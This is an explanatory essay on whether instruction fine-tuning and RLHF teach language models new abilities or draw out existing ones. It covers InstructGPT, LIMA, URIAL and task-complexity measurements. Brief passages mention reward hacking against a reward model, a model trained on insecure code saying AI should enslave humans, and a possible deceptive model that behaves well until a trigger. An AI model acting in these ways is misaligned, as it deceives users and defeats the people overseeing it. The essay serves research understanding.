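# Why the effect of instruction fine-tuning and human feedback on language models is hard to explain

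## Base models, instruction fine-tuning and human feedback

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers turn such a network into an assistant like ChatGPT in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text, most of it from the web. The result is called a base model. In post-training, they train the base model further, on example answers and on people's judgements of answers, until it does what users ask. Post-training costs much less than pretraining but greatly changes the model's behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model new abilities or mostly makes it reliably display abilities it already had in some form, which the field calls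 elicitation.

### What a base model does with a question

The pretraining loss at each position in a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. This loss does not measure helpfulness to users. To generate text, software samples one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the model again. So a base model replies to a question with text that might plausibly follow it in a document, which is sometimes an answer.

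A base model often doesn't answer a request it is given. *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Kahn, 2022) reports an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the company's base model GPT-3 might well continue with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, and then another about the big bang. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike says the model is guessing how the text would continue if it came from a random webpage. This is a good guess, since a page with one such request may well be a list of them.

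*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives more examples. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more story prompts in French. When asked about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, it wrote four multiple-choice options. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) shows that a newer model, a small base model from the Ministral family, also treats an instruction as text to complete, while a fine-tuned version answers it.

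### The training recipe, step by step

The recipe that Ouyang and colleagues used to turn GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, is still the reference point. It has three steps.

The first is instruction fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on these prompts and answers. As Barolo points out, the loss is the same next-token loss as in pretraining, and only the text differs. Developers now often use millions of examples, many of them machine-written.

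Next comes a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. Contractors ranked between four and nine sampled answers to the same prompt, over a set of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairwise comparisons, and the researchers trained a network of 6 billion parameters (weights) to minimise

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

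Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer that the contractor preferred, and $y_l$ is the other answer. $D$ is the set of comparisons, and $E$ is an average over it. The reward model, with weights $\theta$, gives an answer $y$ a score $r_\theta(x,y)$, which is a single number. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, so it can turn the gap between two scores into a probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the gaps.

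The scores are a noisy estimate of a particular group's preferences. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the others' choices about 70% of the time.

The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback proper, or RLHF. The model samples an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The full objective, which training maximises, is

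$$\text{objective}(\phi) = E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}}}\Big[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\Big[\log \pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}(x)\Big]$$

The model in training, with weights $\phi$, gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)$. The starting model, which stays fixed, gives it the probability $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the first step, which turned the base model into this starting model. The first average is taken over prompts and the answers that the model in training produces, denoted by $D_{\pi_\phi^{\text{RL}}}$.

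The logarithm is a penalty for drifting away. An answer that the model now gives twice as often as the starting model did costs $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$, of reward. Averaged over the model's own answers, this log ratio is the KL divergence from the starting model, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its price. The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation, and a model that optimises hard against it can find answers that score well without being good. (With $\gamma$ at zero the objective has a known exact solution, a reweighting of the starting model's answers.)

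The term with $\gamma$ is ordinary next-token training on passages $x$ from the pretraining data $D_{\text{pretrain}}$. Ouyang and colleagues added it because RLHF alone made the model worse at several reading-comprehension and translation benchmarks. Mixing pretraining text back in recovered most of the lost performance and worked better than raising $\beta$.

Many variants now exist. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program to check the answer, as in mathematics or code, instead of using human preferences.

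### InstructGPT's results

In a 2022 comparison, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. That figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a prefix designed to put it into an instruction-following mode. The prefix came from a contest in which two of the researchers had an hour each to come up with one. It closed a noticeable part of the gap without any training, though nowhere near all of it.

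The instruction fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and the reinforcement learning took 60, together about 1.8% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) concluded that the procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, because training with under 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining can teach only a limited amount that is new. That may be right, but the small amount of training doesn't establish it. A model that already has the pieces of a skill might learn to combine them in very few steps, and many people would call that learning something new.

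It is more puzzling that the effect extended to tasks that were rare in the fine-tuning data. Over 96% of that data was English and very little of it was code, yet InstructGPT wrote the French frog story and answered questions about code. GPT-3 can also do such tasks with careful prompting, so InstructGPT's ability to write French surely came from pretraining. It is harder to explain why learning to treat English sentences as requests should change how the model treats French ones, when so little of the training directly encouraged this. However, the evidence is thin. Ouyang and colleagues show selected examples, did not measure the behaviour quantitatively, and report that the model often replied in English to an instruction in another language.

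### The superficial alignment hypothesis and its critics

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known statement of the elicitation view in *LIMA*, for which they fine-tuned a base model on just 1,000 examples. They call it the superficial alignment hypothesis, using "alignment" to mean the training that turns a base model into an assistant. On this view, nearly all of a model's knowledge and capabilities come from pretraining, and alignment only shows the model which of the many formats it has seen to use when it talks to people. If alignment is mostly about style, they reason, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

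*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further. It starts from a similar observation, that fine-tuning on 1,000 samples can produce strong reasoning performance, and concludes that no amount of post-training can bring out a capability that pretraining never supplied. This does not follow, because the fact that a little training was enough for one ability does not show whether a lot of training could have created another.

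On the opposing side, *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) objects to the picture of a neutral core with a detachable filter on top, because fine-tuning and RLHF update the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and so produce a different model. InstructGPT's losses on reading comprehension fit this view, since a change of format alone should not hurt performance there much. But training could change those weights only slightly, or only in ways that select among existing behaviours. A better argument that post-training teaches new abilities comes from critics described in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026). They reason that if the model already had the ability, a few examples should bring performance to its ceiling. Many tasks take far more training than that, so the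 critics conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is incomplete.

Nathan Lambert is one of those critics, but his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes post-training as extracting ability from the base model, which takes a lot of work. His position is therefore closer to the one he criticizes than the slogans suggest. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), by Chen, Perin and colleagues, makes the related criticism that earlier studies showed shallow methods can achieve alignment "to a certain degree", which leaves open how much of real post-training is shallow.

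### What "the ability comes from pretraining" can mean

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that the hypothesis never defines "knowledge" or "capabilities", so supporters and critics can each choose a reading that suits them. At least three readings are in use, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The most permissive version of the claim is that the base model already shows the ability some of the time. If a single sample is correct with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent samples is correct is $1-(1-p)^k$. When $p$ is 1%, a hundred samples include a correct answer about 63% of the time. When $p$ is one in a billion, they include one about once in ten million tries. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) says that a model has the capacity to answer a question if it gives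 the correct answer any probability above zero. But a standard language model gives every token some probability above zero, so by this definition a network with random weights can answer everything. The paper's corollary, that RLHF creates no reasoning capability the base model lacked, therefore reveals very little about training. A useful version of the claim has to fix the number of samples, as pass@k does by measuring the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Lucky guesses can still inflate pass@k, especially when the answer is a single number.

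On a stricter reading, a small intervention brings out the ability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues group the small interventions in the literature into those that use a few training examples, those that change a few parameters, and those that use a prompt and leave the weights unchanged. The reasoning in each case is that the intervention carries too little information to contain the skill, so the skill must already have been in the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure this information as the length in bits of the shortest program that, with access to the model's weights, reaches a given score on a task. The length includes any data or extra weights the program carries.

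By this measure, pretraining makes good scores possible, but reaching them can take a very long program. For the pretrained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, scores on grade-school mathematics problems kept improving until programs reached about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. These lengths are upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist, and the post-training data included the benchmarks' training sets, which probably exaggerates the drop in program length. There is also no principled threshold below which a program counts as short, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set one.

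The most demanding reading is that the internal mechanisms behind the fine-tuned model's behaviour already existed in the base model, and that fine-tuning connects them to new inputs or strengthens their effect. Testing this requires examining the model's internals. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes early work that does so, including a finding that instruction fine-tuning makes more neurons in the lower layers respond to patterns of words around instruction verbs. This may mean that fine-tuning creates new mechanisms for recognising a request, which then feed into existing ones for fulfilling it, but one such finding is weak evidence for the general claim.

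One of these readings can be true of a model when another is false. A base model may occasionally produce a correct answer by recalling a page it was trained on, while the fine-tuned model computes the answer by a new mechanism. Sampling the base model would then find the ability but not the mechanism. Or the base model may already have the full mechanism but almost never use it, because the documents it imitates almost never call for it. In the case of InstructGPT, GPT-3 answered the code question half the time, which is evidence about whether sampling finds the ability. The hour's worth of prompt writing is evidence about whether a small intervention brings it out, but neither result is evidence about whether the mechanism was already there.

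### Why theory has trouble here

Neural network theory can't yet show which of these accounts is right. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), though optimistic about the field, call present understanding "primitive" in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. In their basic description, training starts from random weights, which are easy to describe mathematically, but fine-tuning starts from weights shaped by pretraining, which nobody can write down in a formula. Theorists also need a simple description of the data, and real data distributions "have defied simple characterization". *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (2026) describes the interaction between pretraining data and post-training data as poorly understood. Moreover, theory mostly predicts coarse averages such as the loss. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey,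 cites a proof that a language model within $\epsilon$ of the best possible pretraining loss lets a simple linear classifier sort texts with an error of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This result applies to classification and doesn't predict whether the model will answer a question or follow it with another question. A lower loss also doesn't always mean better answers. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on their demonstrations, the loss on held-out examples began to get worse after a single pass through the data, yet further passes produced answers that people liked better.

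## How little it takes to make a base model follow instructions

If a base model already has most of an assistant's abilities, a small intervention should be enough to bring them out. In 2023, one group of researchers tried this with 1,000 training examples and another with a prompt and no training, and both got a surprisingly good chat assistant. The same interventions work much less well for mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured program lengths and found good evidence that adapting a base model takes little information, but it does not follow that the abilities were already there.

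### LIMA: a thousand examples

For LIMA, Zhou and colleagues wanted varied requests with answers in one consistent style. They took 400 questions with highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow and 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum. They wrote another 200 requests and answers themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The 1,000 examples came to about 750,000 tokens. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA, on them and used no human feedback. As with InstructGPT, lower loss on held-out text did not correlate with better answers, so they picked the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) by hand, using 50 other prompts.

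Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of the April 2023 versions of five other models. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of cases. The comparison with Alpaca is the most informative, because Zhou and colleagues trained it from the same base model, using 52,000 machine-written examples. LIMA usually won, so in this case a carefully chosen dataset worked better than a far larger one.

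Experiments on a smaller LLaMA model point the same way. Removing the quality filter from 2,000 Stack Exchange examples cost half a point on a six-point scale, and uniform wikiHow requests worked less well than varied Stack Exchange ones, while adding more examples of the same kind brought no clear benefit. LIMA could also hold a conversation, although its training set contained none, and 30 sample dialogues made it much better at this. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to teach conversation from nothing. (Later experiments went further and trained on responses alone, with the instructions removed.)

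The evaluation was thin, though. Most of the test prompts came from members of the research team, who had been in contact with the colleagues writing the training prompts. When the researchers examined 50 answers closely, they rated half as excellent and six as failures. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, a forum post, objects that the researchers ran no standard benchmarks and never defined what counts as a "sufficiently" tuned model. It also argues that fine-tuning on a small set of good answers can't rule out imitation of a deceptive writer, because the web contains deceptive writers who behave well until some trigger appears, and the answers fit such a writer as well as an honest one.

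The point about guarantees is fair, but the hypothesis is mainly about where abilities come from, and a model could get every ability from pretraining and still be unsafe. LIMA's safety was mediocre. With 13 training examples about harmful requests, it responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. The post's author concedes that "sufficiently" might have meant only 80%.

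### URIAL: a fixed prompt and no training

URIAL, the method in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), leaves the model's weights unchanged and puts the same 1,011 tokens of text before every request. The text describes a helpful, polite and honest assistant, then gives three sample requests with answers. In the samples, a user asks for types of renewable energy, asks the assistant to play a detective, and asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole some money. The answers open by engaging with the request, give details, often as a numbered list, and close with a friendly summary. The answer about the friend explains what is wrong with the idea and offers constructive advice.

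To evaluate it, they had GPT-4 score responses to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, while ChatGPT scored safety on 200 harmful requests. These are the averages over all six aspects:

| Base model | Base model with a simple template | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
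| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

GPT-4's own answers averaged about 4.8. On the two stronger base models, a page of text scored higher than the developer's fine-tuning, and a different set of three examples worked equally well on Mistral. Style accounts for much of the gain. Llama-2 7B averaged only 3.18 when the sample answers were plainly written and the prompt didn't describe the assistant. Some of that difference may come from the judge, which could be giving higher scores to lists and friendly summaries even when they don't improve the answer. Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a replacement for tuning in all cases, and say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need it.

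"The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs" measured how many tokens tuning changes. A tuned model wrote an answer to each request, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the base model received the request and the answer so far, and the paper recorded where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's choices. Across 1,000 requests with Llama-2 7B as the base model, the token ranked first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly matters of style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Words that carried the facts usually ranked first. The two models differed most at the start of an answer. Two other pairs of base and tuned models gave similar results.

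Lin and colleagues take this as direct evidence that tuning mostly teaches style, but the count makes the base model look more capable than it is. At each position, the base model only predicts the next token after text the tuned model wrote, so it gets credit for continuing a good answer that it might never have started.

A single changed token can also decide whether an answer is right, even though it adds only one to a count of changed tokens. In an example from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, a tuned model adds $204, $160 and $330 and correctly writes $694. Given the same text up to the dollar sign, the base model's most likely next digit is 8, which would start the wrong answer $894.

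### How scores rise with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, turned to tasks that a benchmark can score. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on growing numbers of examples, from 100 to several thousand. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, programming, following detailed instructions, and multihop questions, which require the model to combine two facts. On every task the score $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

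$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the model and the task. This is a power law, so multiplying the number of examples by ten always multiplies the score by the same factor, $10^{1/b}$.

For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66, so the formula gives a score of about 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500, the full training set. Each tenfold increase in examples multiplies the score by 1.35. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it passes 100% at around 280,000 examples, but within the measured range there is no sign that 1,000 examples are enough. Larger and better base models also gained more from the same data.

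Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an over-simplification. Their mathematics results support this, but a power law can also be nearly flat. For the same model on programming, $b$ is 23.43, so ten times as many examples multiply the score by only 1.10. On one of the two instruction-following datasets, the factor is 1.12. These small gains fit well with the view that a few examples are nearly enough for following instructions.

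They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. This fits the view that models learn format quickly and reasoning more slowly, but it doesn't show that the reasoning was new. Fine-tuning might have made the model more reliable at a method it already used occasionally, and accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish this from learning a new method.

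The most damaging result for LIMA comes from a comparison of two models, each made by fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples. The model fine-tuned on LIMA's dataset solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the one fine-tuned on GSM8K problems solved 46.5%. But when Raghavendra and colleagues asked GPT-4o which response was better, using the judging prompt from the LIMA paper, it chose the chattier LIMA-style response 84.4% of the time and the other 0.24% of the time. LIMA's main results and URIAL's both rest on judgements of response quality, so this result is a reason to trust them less where correctness matters. On multihop questions, though, the judge favoured the more accurate model.

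In a final experiment, on knowledge, the researchers collected 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training data ended and wrote a direct question and a multihop question about each. For example, one direct question was who had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the multihop question was who that artist's father is. After fine-tuning on the events, the base model correctly answered 65% of the direct questions and 37% of the multihop ones. A model already trained in multihop reasoning on older facts reached 81% and 55%.

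Fine-tuning can add facts, and practice in reasoning seems to help a model use them. But part of the gap between the practised model and the base model may just be the practised model's better habit of answering. Before either had seen the new events, the practised model already scored 32% on the direct questions, while the base model scored 8%.

### Retraining only the output layer

The last step of a language model is a single matrix, the output layer. It turns the network's internal representation of the text so far into one score for each possible next token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen and colleagues asked how much of tuning this matrix can capture by itself. They kept the rest of a Llama-2 base model fixed, with its representation $f_b(x)$ of the text $x$, and trained only a correction $\Delta W$ to the original output matrix $W_b$.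 The scores then become

$$(W_b + \Delta W)\,f_b(x)$$

They trained $\Delta W$ to bring the resulting next-token probabilities as close as possible, in KL divergence, to those of Llama-2-chat, Meta's tuned version. They call whatever this correction can learn "superficial knowledge", because the correction can change the choice of words but not the processing that comes before.

On tests of toxic and harmful output, the new output layer matched the chat model exactly. (LIMA's data did the opposite and made the base model slightly more toxic.) The picture is different for GSM8K and for TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers to misleading questions. These are the percentages of good answers:

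| Version of Llama-2 | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7 | 6.6 | 34 | 23 |
| With URIAL's prompt | 4.9 | 17.7 | 41 | 50 |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's data | 5.8 | 11.4 | 42 | 51 |
| With a new output layer | 14.0 | 22.6 | 66 | 55 |
| Chat model | 23.0 | 32.4 | 68 | 71 |

The new output layer recovered an average of 58% of the chat model's gain in mathematics, and Chen and colleagues attribute the rest to deeper changes in how the model reasons and uses context. Their example is the $694 problem, which asks for the total price of several dozen pastries at three different prices per dozen. The base model adds the three prices and gets $203. With the new output layer, it starts with a phrase about finding the total cost and correctly multiplies each price by the number of dozens, but then makes a mistake adding the three products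 and gets $894.

It is odd to call this restyling, because part of what looks like style also gets the model to reason. The new output layer changed only the choice of words, but those words led the model to use the right method, since a model that has written "To find the total cost" tends to continue with the steps.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object to the method itself, because they see no reason to restrict "superficial" to what a linear map can extract from the last layer. The output layer is large because it has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, and retraining it gave poor scores for its size in their tests on Olmo3-7B. A prompt is much smaller, yet it changes the activity in every layer. Poor arithmetic after retraining only the output layer is therefore weak evidence that the base model lacked the ability.

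### Lambert's elicitation account

Nathan Lambert accepts much of this criticism and still sees post-training as mostly elicitation. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he compares post-training to a Formula 1 season. A team starts with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year improving the aerodynamics, and the best teams gain more from this than from a new chassis. His example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions with nearly the same pretraining.

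He thinks the LIMA paper has the right intuition for the wrong reasons. A few thousand examples can transform a model's results on chat evaluations, but the gains often don't carry over to harder tasks. Base models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write long chains of reasoning, then do better on other reasoning tests too, which he considers far from superficial.

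The main counterargument Lambert discusses is that post-training teaches specific skills. OpenMathInstruct 2, a dataset for fine-tuning on mathematics, improved scores with up to 14.3 million examples, which seems like a lot for bringing out abilities the base model already has. He replies that the vast majority of the gain came early, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now raises scores more than those millions of examples did.

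The racing analogy doesn't obviously help him, since a new front wing adds a part that the chassis didn't already contain. He also defines post-training broadly enough to include mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected data that can involve a lot of new text. He admits that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and says it is often safer to assume the model saw it in pretraining. Under that assumption, nearly any improvement counts as elicitation, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against his account.

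Knowing which training method a developer used doesn't help much either in telling whether a model learned something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations may teach a model behaviours it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify what it could already do.

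### Task complexity: measuring an intervention in bits

A thousand examples, a page of prompt and a new output layer are all small in some sense, but comparing their sizes requires a common measure, such as program length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define this measure as follows.

A task $T$ consists of a distribution over inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. For GSM8K the inputs are word problems, and an output scores 1 if it solves the problem and 0 if it doesn't. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at score $\delta$ is then the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches it:

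$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\,\}$$

Now let the program consult the weights $\theta$ of a language model, without counting them towards its length. Write $P_\theta$ for a program with this access. The conditional complexity is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

The difference, $I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$, is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks have a high $C(T_\delta)$ but a low $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$, even at a good score. No algorithm can compute $C(T_\delta)$ or $C(T_\delta\mid\theta)$ in general, so the measured lengths are only upper bounds.

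In practice, a program is a Python script and any data included with it, not counting standard software libraries. The researchers built three kinds of program.

Some contain a prompt, compressed using the language model itself. The method, called arithmetic coding, uses $-\log_2 q$ bits to store a token to which the model gives probability $q$. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. Text that the model predicts well therefore takes very few bits to store.

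Other programs contain training examples, compressed in the same way. Such a program unpacks the examples one batch at a time, takes a training step on each batch, and then answers the test questions with the fine-tuned model. It doesn't need to store the new weights because it can recreate them.

The rest use an adapter, usually LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, an adapter of rank $r$ has $r(d_{\text{in}}+d_{\text{out}})$ numbers of 16 bits each. A rank-1 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 numbers, or about 131,000 bits, compared with 268 million for the full matrix. A variant also learns how few bits each number needs.

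An earlier group compressed the weight changes from fine-tuning to about one bit per parameter and took this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds. But for SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, one bit per parameter is still 3 billion bits, a hundred times the size of the compressed mathematics training set.

### What the measurements show

Vergara-Browne and colleagues used SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo3, all open models with public training data and intermediate checkpoints. They tested the models on mathematics (GSM8K), English-to-French translation, and instruction following (IFEval). IFEval gives the model rules that software can check, such as using no commas or writing only in lower case, and scores whether the response obeys them.

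Without help, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a math benchmark. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. The script alone takes up around 3,000 to 4,000 bits in programs of this kind, so very little of the program is information about mathematics. A 151-kilobyte program raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer ones did hardly any better. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations.

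Of the three kinds of program, prompts did best at the shortest lengths, training examples at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest. They are therefore more like different ways of using a limited number of bits than competing arguments for the hypothesis.

The best GSM8K score any program reached was 1.1% with a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B and 67.6% with the pretrained weights. On IFEval, the best scores were 26.6% and 68.5%. The 26.6% is probably due more to the test than to the network, because a response can avoid commas by accident, even if it makes no sense.

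Post-training also shortened the programs needed for instruction following. Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 25 million bits to reach its best IFEval score. Afterwards, extra length made little difference beyond roughly 10,000 bits, about 2,500 times less. Vergara-Browne and colleagues read this as support for the view that post-training draws out what the model learned in pretraining.

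Post-training also raised the best scores in their data, which fits this view less well. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. No program they tried got the pretrained model to those levels, even those that fine-tuned every weight. Better or more varied data might have done it, so this doesn't prove that post-training created an ability, but easier access to existing abilities is clearly not the whole effect.

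The sizes of these reductions are uncertain, partly because at least one of the upper bounds is very loose. The 6-gigabyte program for SmolLM3 on GSM8K has about 50 billion bits, roughly enough to store all 3 billion weights at 16 bits each. The compressed training set takes only about 30 million bits, and a program that contained it and repeated the same fine-tuning should produce practically the same weights. If so, the true complexity is at least a thousand times lower than the published bound.

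Part of the drop may also come from training on similar problems, because post-training included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval. And some of the drop may well have happened before post-training began, because the "pretrained" checkpoints come from the end of the first stage of pretraining, so the comparison includes all the training after that. SmolLM3 was trained on 3.2 trillion tokens in its later pretraining stages, about 85 times the 37.5 billion in its post-training. Olmo3-7B's mid-training was much smaller, at 150 billion tokens, but still over three times the size of its post-training.

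### Does little information mean the ability was already present?

When adding a few hundred bits to a model makes it good at word problems, the rest of the information must have come from the weights, because a few hundred bits can't contain the rules of arithmetic, let alone English. But solving word problems also takes computation, and the number of bits in a program doesn't measure how much computation it does.

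The rules of chess fit on a page. A short program could contain those rules, code to create a network with random weights, and a loop in which the network plays against itself and learns from the results. If it ran for long enough, it could produce a very strong player. The network would have to learn this skill, because neither the rules nor the random network had it at the start, even though almost no information came in from outside.

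Stranger still, the definition of task complexity, taken literally, implies that even the strongest chess network contains hardly any information about playing chess. A short program can in principle find a perfect move by searching every possible continuation, though it would never finish in practice, so $C(T_\delta)$ is small for chess at any score. The information a model contains about a task can't exceed $C(T_\delta)$.

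The program lengths that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured also leave out the computation needed for training. Some of the programs contain training examples and run gradient descent on them when started, using up to 32,768 examples or the full dataset, but only the examples count towards the length. The measured length would therefore be the same whether training built a new mechanism for carrying digits or switched on an existing one. Other programs contain adapters trained beforehand. The researchers trained the mathematics adapters on 395,000 problems, then counted the adapter but not the work of finding it. Something short can still take a long search to find, just as a six-digit lock combination holds only about 20 bits but can take a million tries.

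The formal version of the hypothesis is meant to apply only to tasks that are complex without a model, which would exclude chess. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues can't estimate $C(T_\delta)$, because that would require finding the shortest program that solves word problems without a pretrained model. The assumption that this program must be long is plausible for tasks that require English, because they draw on a huge vocabulary and many facts about the world, but it is less obvious for the arithmetic and planning that those tasks also involve.

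Improvement from a prompt is better evidence of existing ability than improvement from a training program of the same length. A prompt changes no weights, so whatever mechanism the model uses to answer must already be in the weights, even if the model needs to write out several steps to use it. The 4,358-bit program for Olmo3-32B was probably a prompt, given its length, and it more than doubled the best score any of the base models got unaided. This is strong evidence that the 32-billion-parameter model could already do most grade-school word problems. For Olmo3-7B, prompts brought only modest gains on the same test, and larger gains required training examples or adapters. Those larger gains could have come from old mechanisms or new ones, and we can't tell which from the number of bits.

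## How far fine-tuning spreads beyond its training examples

Fine-tuning often changes how a model responds to requests that look nothing like its training examples. A base model fine-tuned only on poems will answer a question about American history, and a chat model fine-tuned only on insecure code will sometimes say that AI should enslave humans. The most popular explanation is that fine-tuning changes which task, or which character, the model infers from its input. This explanation fits many of the results, but it predicted few of them, and it does not easily explain an effect called subliminal learning.

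### Answering without instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned base models on the roughly 1,000 good answers in LIMA, with the instructions deleted. Although nothing in this training connected a question to its answer, the model answered the question it was given. In 43% of comparisons, a language model judge preferred its answers to those of the same base model fine-tuned on LIMA's instructions and answers together, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won only 2.4% of its comparisons.

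Fewer than 10% of LIMA's answers could have revealed their instructions by restating them at the start, and removing the restatements made almost no difference.

Hewitt and colleagues think that the base model already connects instructions to answers. Given an instruction, Llama-2 7B assigned the matching answer a higher probability than the answer to some other instruction 80.4% of the time. After instruction fine-tuning, the figure was 77.4%. A model that ignored the instruction would score 50%. On this view, a base model fails to answer because it gives even more probability to text that isn't an answer, such as another request. Training on answers without instructions would make answers in general more likely, and the model would still favor the one that matches the instruction. Shared vocabulary may explain part of the 80.4% result, since an answer about tiramisu repeats words from a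 request for tiramisu.

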